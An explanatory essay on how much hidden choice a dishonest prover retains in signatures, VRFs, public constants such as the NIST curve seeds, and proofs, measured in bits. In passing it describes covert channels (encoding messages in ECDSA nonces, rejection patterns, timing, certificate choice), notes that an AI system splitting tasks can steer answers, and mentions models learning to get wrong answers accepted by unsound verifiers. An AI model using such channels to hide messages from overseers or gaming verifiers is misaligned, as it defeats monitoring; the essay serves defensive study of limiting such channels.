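In plain ECDSA, the signer picks k at random for each signature. If the signer uses the same k for two messages with hashes h₁ and h₂, anyone can compute k = (h₁ − h₂)/(s₁ − s₂) and then the private key. Pornin warns that attackers may be able to exploit even slight biases in k, and that smartcards and similar devices often lack a good source of randomness.

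Pornin's solution computes k from the private key and the message with a keyed hash function. The result looks random to anyone without the private key, but the same message always gives the same k and therefore the same signature. The method works with existing software because verifiers "need not be changed or even be aware of the process", so they don't check that the signer used it.

A small curve shows how much choice this leaves. The curve Y² = X³ + 2X + 2 modulo 17 has a point G = (5, 1) of order q = 19. Suppose the private key is 2, so U = (6, 3), the message's hash is h = 4, and Pornin's method gives k = 9. Then 9G = (7, 6), so r = 7 and s = (4 + 14)/9 = 2, and an honest signer always issues (7, 2) for this message. The verifier computes 2G + 13U = 28G = 9G, finds the X-coordinate 7 and accepts.

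A dishonest signer can pick k for itself. k = 1 gives (5, 14) and k = 2 gives (6, 8), and the verifier accepts both. Only k = 7 and k = 12 are unusable, because they make r zero. The other 16 values give 16 different valid signatures on the same message, so the signer has 4 bits of selection freedom. On P-256, a standard curve where q is close to 2^256, it has about 256 bits.

An accomplice who holds the private key can recover the signer's choice of k, since k = (h + xr)/s. For the signature (7, 2), k = 18/2 = 9. The signer could therefore use an encrypted message of almost 32 bytes as k, and everyone else would see an ordinary signature. Without the private key, the accomplice can still receive a few bits if the signer tries different values of k until r ends in those bits. Sending 20 bits this way takes about a million tries.

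Even someone who only relays the signature has one bit of choice, because they can replace s with q − s. This turns the verifier's point into its mirror image, which has the same X-coordinate, so (7, 2) becomes (7, 17) and is still valid. A verifier can prevent this by accepting only values of s below q/2, but on P-256 the signer would still have about 255 bits of choice.

The verifier could check how the signer derived k by rerunning the computation, but it would need the private key, and could then sign messages itself. It also can't tell from a signature alone how k was derived. Pornin describes a variant that adds a counter to the hash input, which gives a new signature every time, and outsiders cannot distinguish these signatures from plain ECDSA ones. Asking for two signatures on the same message can expose a signer whose signatures vary, but not one that follows a different fixed rule.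 A proof that the signer derived k correctly, which reveals nothing about the private key, could enforce the method, but verifiers would need new software.

### When only one signature is valid

RSA, an older signature scheme, can do better. The public key consists of a number n, normally the product of two secret primes, and an exponent e. If M is the number that encodes the message, a signature s is valid when

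s^e ≡ M (mod n).

If raising to the power e modulo n gives a different result for each number from 0 to n − 1, exactly one s is valid for each M. For example, if n = 33, e = 3 and M = 5, the only valid signature is 14, since 14³ = 2744 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. The signature is valid however the signer found it, so the verifier has nothing to check about the method.

This holds only if the verifier rejects numbers of n or more, since 47 would otherwise pass as well as 14. The message encoding must also involve no randomness. The older "type 1" RSA padding meets this condition, but a newer encoding called PSS mixes in a random value, which the signer can choose.

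The signer could also publish a bad key, such as n = 35 with e = 3. Cubing is not one-to-one modulo 35, because 3 divides 7 − 1, so for M = 8 the signatures 2, 22 and 32 are all valid. Some other messages have no valid signature, but a signer that wants a choice of signatures may accept that. The equation gives a unique answer only if somebody has made sure that the key has the right form.

### Two kinds of uniqueness in RFC 9381

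Verifiable random functions (VRFs) make this dependence on the key explicit. A VRF gives the holder of a secret key one output β for each input α. The output looks random to everyone else until the holder publishes a proof π, which anyone can check with the public key PK. Some blockchains use VRF outputs to select the members that vote on the next step, so a member with a choice of two valid outputs could influence whether it is selected.

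Goldberg, Reyzin and colleagues, in *RFC 9381*, define uniqueness to mean that for any fixed public key and input, "it is infeasible to find proofs for more than one VRF output". They distinguish two versions:

- Full uniqueness: an adversary cannot find a public key, an input and two valid proofs that lead to different outputs, even if it makes the keys itself.
- Trusted uniqueness: the same holds if the prescribed procedure generated the keys, even if the adversary then learns both of them. It is "not guaranteed to hold if the adversary gets to choose the VRF public key".

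The RSA version of a VRF uses the signature on α as the proof and a hash of the signature as the output. With a properly generated key there is only one valid signature, so the output is unique however much computing power the prover has. But a malformed key, such as one with n = 35, can allow more than one valid signature, so the scheme has only trusted uniqueness. Goldberg and colleagues forbid its use where an adversary might generate the keys, unless there is separate proof that the key has the right form.

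The elliptic-curve version has full uniqueness. The public key is Y = xB, where B is a fixed point and x is secret. Both sides hash α to a point H, and the prover sends Γ = xH, which determines the output. It then has to show that the x in Γ is the same as the x in Y. It picks a number k, computes

c = Hash(Y, H, Γ, kB, kH) and s = k + cx (mod q),

and sends c and s along with Γ. The verifier computes sB − cY and sH − cΓ. For an honest prover these are kB and kH, so hashing them with Y, H and Γ gives c again.

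Suppose the prover instead sends Γ′ = x′H, where x′ differs from x. It must put two points, aB and bH, into the hash. The proof passes only if s equals both a + cx and b + cx′, which requires c = (a − b)/(x′ − x). The hash determines the 128-bit value c, so each attempt succeeds with probability about 2^−128. A specially prepared public key doesn't help, because every point Y the prover could use equals xB for exactly one x. However, the verifier must get the curve and B from a trusted source.

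This is weaker than canonical soundness in that it doesn't cover provers with unlimited computing power. A prover that could try about 2^128 hashes would probably find a second output.

Both kinds of uniqueness hold only for a given public key. If a prover knows α before it registers a key, it can generate a million key pairs and register the one whose output it likes best, which gives it about 20 bits of choice. The key should therefore be final before anyone can predict α. If it is, and the verifier also checks that the key is valid, the elliptic-curve version gives an output that looks random even if the prover generated its key maliciously.

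A software error can break the guarantee even if the mathematics is right. Schorn (2023), in *Rigging the Vote*, describes an implementation oversight that broke the uniqueness of a VRF. This could let a participant rig the selection of a blockchain's voting committee.

### An authority that chooses a public parameter

An RSA key belongs to one signer, but some cryptographic values are shared by everyone. For example, Goemans and colleagues imagine a central authority that broadcasts a prime p and a generator g. Security depends on how hard it is to find a from g^a modulo p.

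The authority could build p around a secret polynomial that makes this much easier for anyone who knows the polynomial. Users' checks that p is prime and that g is a generator would still pass. There are around 2^2036 primes with 2,048 binary digits, so the authority has many to search for a suitable one.

A canonical-answer proof would remove the choice. If the rule is to take the smallest prime p above 100 for which (p − 1)/2 is also prime, and then the smallest generator modulo p, the canonical pair is (107, 2). The authority shows that 101 fails because 50 is even, that 103 fails because 51 = 3 × 17, and that the other numbers between 100 and 107 are composite. It shows that 2 is a generator by checking that neither 2² nor 2^53 is 1 modulo 107. A prover that preferred 167, which also meets the condition on p, would have to prove the false claim that 107 does not. The authority could introduce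 a weakness only by influencing the rule.

### The seeds of the NIST curves

The curves that ECDSA uses are also public constants. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a list of them, including P-256. Each curve over a prime field came with a 160-bit seed, and hashing the seed gives the number that determines the coefficient b in the curve's equation. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) provided the seeds without any explanation. The seed for P-256, in hexadecimal, is

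C49D3608 86E70493 6A6678E1 139D26B7 819F7E90.

The technical standard behind the procedure called such curves "verifiably at random". Anyone can hash the seed, confirm that it leads to the published b, and check that the curve meets the requirements. The hash prevents the NSA from choosing b first and finding a seed to match, but the NSA could have tried many seeds and published one whose curve it liked. If one seed in several hundred gives a suitable curve, roughly 2^150 of the 2^160 possible seeds would pass the check.

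People at the time remembered an innocent explanation, which Filippo Valsorda recounts in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*. Jerry Solinas of the NSA was said to have hashed an English sentence such as "Jerry deserves a raise" and then forgotten the exact words. Solinas died in early 2023. Later that year Valsorda offered $12,288 to anyone who could find the sentences, or triple that if the money went to charity. He acknowledged that finding them would not settle everything, since the NSA could have tried many sentences too.

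In October 2026 an internal Claude model at Anthropic found the real origin of the seeds in under half an hour. Valsorda (2026) explains in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* that they came from a program, not from sentences. The program started drand48, a standard random number generator, from the computer's clock, took 20 bytes at a time as a candidate seed, and rejected candidates that did not give a valid curve. For P-256 the starting value was 871696354, the number of seconds from the beginning of 1970 to 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the published seed was the 1,842nd candidate. Valsorda wrote a separate version of the program and got the same seeds. Robinson (2026) reports in *A Good Day for Cryptography* that the Anthropic team gave the bounty to the Internet Security Research Group, the nonprofit behind Let's Encrypt.

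Coincidence is an implausible explanation for the match. The generator accepts 2^32 starting values. Even with 8,192 candidates from each, it would produce only 2^45 of the 2^160 possible strings, so an unrelated seed would appear among them with a probability of about 2^−115. drand48 is far too predictable for generating secret keys, but that doesn't matter here because the seeds were always going to be public.

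### What the reconstruction leaves unexplained

The program's output does not match the published list exactly. Valsorda found that two undocumented criteria must have been at work. One is fairly clear: the program rejected a curve if the number of its points took more binary digits to write than the prime p. The other is unknown. After applying the documented rules and the first of these criteria, Valsorda was left with about twice as many valid seeds as were published:

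| Start of the run (UTC) | Published curves | Valid seeds | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 May 1997, 15:49:03 | prime239v1, v2 and v3 | 8 | 5 |
| 18 May 1997, 14:45:34 | P-192, prime192v2 and v3 | 5 | 2 |
| 8 August 1997, 01:12:04 | P-521 | 1 | 0 |
| 16 August 1997, 01:52:34 | P-256 | 2 | 1 |
| 30 August 1997, 14:50:08 | P-384 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 April 1998, 12:52:07 | P-224 | 4 | 3 |

For P-256, the 876th candidate was valid, but the program or its users passed over it. Valsorda considers two innocent explanations, but neither fits well. The program may have used the same random number generator while checking curves and so skipped some candidates, although the gaps are irregular. Or a bug may have given the wrong result half the time, since the calculations, which take minutes today, were barely possible in 1997. Deliberate selection would also leave valid seeds unpublished, so the table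 alone cannot rule it out.

Valsorda's argument against a backdoor therefore doesn't depend on an innocent explanation for the missing seeds. Suppose the NSA could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998 as the starting value, and any of the first 16 valid curves that followed. Two years have about 63 million seconds, so that gives about a billion options, or just under 30 bits. Allowing all 2^32 possible starting values, not just clock times, raises the total to 36 bits.

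Thirty bits of freedom are too few for the most specific attack anyone had proposed. In 2017 Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described a technique that would have used 70 bits of freedom in the seed, about a trillion times as many possibilities, to reach a hypothetical class of 2^61 weak curves. Valsorda concludes that the finding rules out this technique, and now recommends the NIST curves over Curve25519, a popular alternative that Bernstein designed.

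The reconstruction still leaves the NSA a billion options, so it could have found a weak curve if at least one curve in a billion had a weakness that only the NSA knew about. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes had already argued in 2015 that such a large class of weak curves was unlikely to have escaped other researchers for so long, and Valsorda finds this convincing. But their argument depends on what cryptographers would have noticed, whereas the count of 30 bits follows from how the program worked. The seeds also don't explain the other choices in the standard, such as the primes.

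Luck was part of the reason anyone could reconstruct the seeds. If the NSA had used a strong source of randomness, the choice would have been at least as innocent, but nobody could have found where the seeds came from or told them apart from carefully selected ones.

### Constants with little room for choice

Designers can avoid this uncertainty by explaining each choice when they publish a constant. The website SafeCurves calls a curve "fully rigid" if its makers have explained the whole process that produced it. For example, they might choose the smallest prime above 2^224 and then the smallest positive b that meets a list of security criteria. A "somewhat rigid" process has unexplained parts that leave only a few bits of control, and a "manipulatable" one leaves more. Now that its origin is known, P-256 looks closer to "somewhat rigid" than it did before.

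Full rigidity resembles a canonical answer because the rule allows only one valid output, but the designer can still choose the rule. Valsorda doubts that any rule is objectively the best and notes that people can argue rationally for many different choices. If a design involves ten decisions with four defensible options each, the designer can choose among about a million combinations, which amounts to 20 bits of freedom.

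Another approach makes the output depend on something nobody controls. CryptoExperts' *Million Dollar Curve* proposes to generate a curve from the results of national lotteries around the world in February 2016. Anyone can look up the draws and repeat the calculation. This constrains the designers only if they commit to the lotteries and the procedure before the draws. Otherwise they could try different combinations afterwards, much as someone could have tried different seeds.

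## What a dishonest prover can still influence when the answer is fixed

Canonical soundness prevents the prover from choosing the answer, except with a small probability of error. The table lists what can still vary for a user who asks 1,000 questions, including some things the prover controls.

| What can still vary | Who controls it | How much |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the verifier outputs s(x) or ⊥ | The prover | Up to 1 bit per question, or 1,000 bits in total |
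| Whether an error produces another output | The prover, with luck | About 2 chances in ten billion per question, after a vote over 400 runs |
| The messages in an accepted proof | The prover | From zero to thousands of bits, if anyone reads or keeps them |
| Which answer is canonical | Whoever sets the question and the rule | log₂ of the number of different answers they can bring about |

### Rejections and errors

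A prover can always cause a rejection by sending nothing or by sending a proof that fails. Each question therefore has two possible outcomes, the fixed answer or a rejection, and choosing between them conveys at most one bit. Over 1,000 questions, that is at most 1,000 bits, compared with about 255,000 bits if the verifier accepted any non-residue for 1,000 different 256-bit primes.

The total also depends on how the user responds to rejections. If the user stops at the first rejection, only 1,001 outcomes are possible, and the prover's choice carries just under 10 bits. If the user allows up to 40 rejections and throws away the whole batch when there are more, about 2^238 patterns are possible, and the choice carries about 238 bits.

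A verifier that needs the prover's help cannot get rid of this bit. If it outputs some other valid answer instead of ⊥, the prover can choose between two answers. For example, if the canonical non-residue modulo 17 is 6 and the verifier falls back on 3, the prover can make it output either. If the verifier instead falls back on accepting any valid answer, the prover can again choose any of the eight non-residues.

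The definition of canonical soundness also doesn't cover when an answer arrives. If the time limit is one second and someone records arrival times to the nearest millisecond, the prover can choose from about 1,000 times, which gives it control over about 10 more bits per question. Releasing every output at the deadline removes these bits.

Errors matter much less, because repeating the proof can make them as rare as the user needs.

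### The question and the rule

Even if the prover cannot choose the answer, the designer of the rule that fixes it may have been able to. A designer who can put the candidates in any order can make any of the eight non-residues modulo 17 canonical, and so controls the three bits that the prover no longer controls. But the designer chooses only once, so picking one of 1,000 rules gives at most 10 bits of influence in total, however many primes the rule later applies to.

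Whoever picks the question can also influence the answer. If the canonical answer is the least non-residue, the answers for the primes 17, 19, 23 and 71 are 3, 2, 5 and 7. Someone who can choose which of these primes to ask about can therefore choose among four answers, which is two bits of influence. An AI system can have this influence too, because it writes its own questions when it splits a large task into smaller problems, and canonical answers don't limit how it splits the task.

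These counts measure how much choice the prover has, not how harmful the answer is. A canonical answer can be harmful even if nobody chose it for that reason, as with the program whose security flaw the tests missed.

### One greatest common divisor, many certificates

A problem can have a single valid answer and still have many valid proofs. The greatest common divisor of 12 and 18 is 6, whatever method anyone uses to find it. To prove this, a prover can send two whole numbers z₀ and z₁, called Bézout coefficients, such that

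12z₀ + 18z₁ = 6.

The verifier checks that 12z₀ + 18z₁ = 6 and that 6 divides both 12 and 18. Any common divisor of 12 and 18 also divides 12z₀ + 18z₁, so it divides 6 and cannot be larger than 6.

The pairs (−1, 1) and (2, −1) are both valid certificates, because 12(−1) + 18(1) = 6 and 12(2) + 18(−1) = 6. Adding 3 to z₀ and subtracting 2 from z₁ gives another valid pair, so there are infinitely many. If the verifier accepts only coefficients between −1,000 and 1,000, there are 667 valid pairs. The prover can then convey about 9.4 bits through its choice of certificate, even though it can convey none through the answer.

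The extended version of Euclid's algorithm always produces (−1, 1) for these two numbers. As with Lenstra's method, this determines what an honest run sends but doesn't restrict what the verifier accepts. Here the verifier can make the certificate unique with one more check. If it requires z₀ to be at least 0 and less than 18/6 = 3, only (2, −1) passes.

### Models trained to prove their answers

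*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) used these certificates to study "self-proving models", which give an answer and then prove it to a verifier that people have written and analysed. With a proof, a user can find out whether the answer to a particular question is right, which they can't learn from a high average accuracy.

Amit and colleagues trained a small language model, with 6.3 million parameters, on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. They used three methods:

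- In transcript learning, the model learns to imitate exchanges that the verifier accepted. Each example contains two numbers, their greatest common divisor and a pair of coefficients.
- In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model writes its own proofs, and the training reinforces the ones that the verifier accepts. The model must already succeed some of the time, or there is nothing to reinforce.
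- In annotated transcript learning, the examples also include the first few steps of Euclid's algorithm. The model writes these steps out before its proof, and a simple program removes them before the proof reaches the verifier.

They then tested the models on 1,000 new pairs:

| Training | Correct answer | Correct answer with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% |
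| Transcripts, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Annotated transcripts | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Training with annotated transcripts was also much faster, at about 75 minutes per run, than training with feedback, which took more than a month on one graphics processor. The annotated models also proved answers for some pairs that need more steps than their annotations contained, so they weren't just copying out Euclid's algorithm.

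The success rates are averages for these models over random pairs of numbers. Soundness is a property of the verifier, and it holds for every pair and every prover, including a dishonest one with unlimited computing power. The soundness error here is zero because no coefficients can make the verifier accept a wrong divisor.

Soundness doesn't help a model prove its correct answers. The model trained only on plain transcripts gave a correct answer without an acceptable proof for about 38% of the pairs, and the verifier rejected these along with the wrong answers. So a rejection alone doesn't show whether the model was wrong, couldn't prove a correct answer, or withheld the proof.

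The main definition of a self-proving model assumes that every question has exactly one correct answer. Amit and colleagues also give a version for questions with several correct answers, but it provides ordinary soundness rather than canonical soundness. This version also requires that an honest prover can get every correct answer accepted. A verifier that accepted only Lenstra's 6 modulo 17 would fail this requirement, unless its designer redefined the task so that 6 was the only correct answer.

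Training on a verifier's decisions has since become common. In November 2024, Lambert and colleagues used one version, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, to train the language model Tülu 3, and other groups have applied it to medical reasoning, computer vision and robotics. However, in the MIT lecture *Self-Proving Models*, Paradise (2026) points out that the verifiers in this later work have "rarely been provably sound". Without soundness, a model may learn to get wrong answers accepted, which is a much bigger problem than a choice between valid certificates. The open problems Paradise lists include building practical models for sound verifiers, perhaps with languages based on Lean, and training one model that can prove its answers to many verifiers.

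### Three versions of one Lean proof

The generalized Riemann hypothesis, which bounds the search for the least non-residue, is an example of the same thing on a far larger scale. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare Lean proofs to certificates in cryptography, because a program can efficiently check that they support a claim. By the end of November 2026, the hypothesis had three very different certificates:

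| Version | Date | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Original, by Alpöge and Claude | 20 November | 17 million lines |
| Readable rewriting, by Sernau and colleagues with Claude | 25 November | 300,000 lines |
| Compact rewriting, by Sernau and colleagues with Claude | 25 November | 76,000 lines |

The original is more than 220 times as long as the compact version, although both prove the same five theorems and Lean's kernel accepts both. Rubinstein compiled all 175,187 files of the original and all 794 of the compact version and found that both depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

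For the compact version, Rubinstein also ran a program that compares the five statements with a separate file. Without this check, a prover that supplies both the statements and the proofs might validly prove a slightly different theorem from the one people wanted.

Earlier, the task was to find a proof of these theorems, so each version of the proof counted as a different valid answer. If the task is instead to say whether the theorems are true, the only valid answer is "yes", and the versions are different certificates for it. The prover can't choose the answer, but it still has a great deal of choice in how to write the certificate. If 1,000 of the 76,000 lines could each take either of two forms without affecting the rest, there would be 2^1000 acceptable certificates, and the choice among them would carry 1,000 bits.

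### Proofs with only one successful strategy

Some proof systems remove this choice as well. Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum (2020), in *Constant-Round Interactive Proofs for Delegating Computation*, define an unambiguous interactive proof for a yes-or-no question. It has a prescribed prover P, which specifies every message, and it meets two conditions:

- Prescribed completeness: for every x, if the prover follows P, the verifier always outputs the correct yes or no.
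- Unambiguity: for every x and every prover, if the prover first departs from P in round i, the verifier outputs ⊥ with probability at least 1 − ε. This holds whatever coins the verifier tossed before round i, and the probability is over its coins from that round on.

Under ordinary soundness, a prover with a true claim can use any proof the verifier accepts, but unambiguity requires it to send exactly the prescribed messages.

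The sum-check protocol has this property. In the earlier example, the polynomial P satisfies P(0, b, c) = b, which sums to 2 over the four settings of b and c. Suppose the prover truthfully claims that the sum is 2. The prescribed first message is the polynomial 2b, which passes the verifier's check because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 2. The constant polynomial 1 would also pass, because 1 + 1 = 2.

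But if the prover sends 1 and the verifier then picks the random number 40, the prover must claim that P(0, 40, c) adds up to 1 over c = 0 and c = 1. The true sum is 80, so the prover has turned a true claim into a false one by departing from the prescribed message. With arithmetic modulo 101, it succeeds in defending the false claim with probability at most 2/101.

Goldwasser and colleagues point out that pseudodeterministic proofs don't guarantee a unique accepted proof. For example, the proof that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 12 and 18 is canonically sound with or without the condition that z₀ is 0, 1 or 2, but the accepted coefficients are unique only with that condition.

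Unambiguity also doesn't determine the answer to a search problem, since it applies to questions that already have one correct answer. But the answer and the proof can both be unique. Berger, Goyal and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs* that the layered-circuit protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum is unambiguous. When a prover uses it to prove the output of a deterministic program, the program determines the answer, and the verifier's coins then determine every message of an accepted proof, except with small probability.

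Repetition reduces the error of canonical soundness, but Reingold and colleagues explain that it does not reduce ε, because a prover can depart from P in one copy and follow it in the rest. A majority vote makes this worse. If the verifier needs more than half of 400 runs to agree, the prover can send whatever it likes in 199 of them without changing the output. Each run therefore needs a small ε from the start, which sum-check can achieve with a larger prime.

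Reingold and colleagues introduced unambiguity to verify many statements together with less work than running a separate proof for each, not to limit hidden choices. Suppose one of 1,000 statements is false. The prover sends a checksum that combines its replies about all the statements, and under the protocol, a wrong reply about one statement leads to wrong replies about others. Checking a random sample is then likely to find a wrong reply. If true statements had several acceptable replies, the prover could switch between them to make the checksum fit.

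Berger and colleagues have since further reduced the communication needed. For k statements, their method multiplies communication by a factor that grows only like a power of log k and by another that depends on the number of rounds. The best earlier method needed communication at least proportional to k. Their method applies to proofs in which the verifier's messages are its random coins, and it keeps the combined proof unambiguous.

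### Discarding the proof

A simpler approach is to let the verifier check the proof, output s(x) or ⊥, and delete everything else. People then see the same output whichever valid proof the prover sent. For the greatest common divisor of 12 and 18, with coefficients between −1,000 and 1,000, the counts are:

| What people can see afterwards | Possible records | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Only 6 or ⊥ | 2 | 1 |
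| 6 with any accepted pair of coefficients, or ⊥ | 668 | 9.4 |
| 6 with the pair (2, −1), or ⊥ | 2 | 1 |
| Every pair the prover sent, accepted or not | 4,004,001 | 21.9 |

Keeping failed proofs gives a dishonest prover the most choice, because it can send anything if its proof doesn't need to be accepted. Unambiguity restricts only the messages that lead to acceptance, so a log of rejected proofs can carry more information from the prover than a log of accepted ones.

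Once a proof is discarded, nobody can check it again. For many interactive proofs this is a small loss, because a saved transcript is weak evidence for anyone who wasn't there. A prover that knew the verifier's coin flips in advance could have produced a convincing transcript for a false claim, and an outsider may be unable to tell whether that happened.

Much would be lost if the verifier of a Lean proof output only "yes", because there would be no proof to recheck or explain. Anyone can recheck the Lean files, and mathematicians also want to know why the theorem is true. Rubinstein has used AI models to help draft a 265-page guide to the argument for the Riemann zeta function, though it is unfinished and still rests on 13 hypotheses that it does not prove outright.

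The verifier can sometimes remove the prover's choices from a proof and leave it valid. In the example with 12 and 18, it can replace z₀ with its remainder after division by 3 and recompute z₁. This turns all 667 valid pairs into (2, −1), much as the verifier for graph isomorphism turns any isomorphism into the first one.

Nobody knows a practical way to enforce a canonical choice of proof for Lean theorems in general. One could make the first of the shortest proofs canonical, but the prover would then have to show that no shorter proof exists. In standard formal systems, deciding whether a statement has a proof within a given length is NP-complete if the length limit counts towards the size of the input. The collapse theorem therefore makes it unlikely that a constant-round verifier could enforce any canonical choice of proof for all theorems. A trusted person or program could rewrite the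 prover's version before anyone else reads it, but would then choose the wording and might carry over some of the prover's choices.
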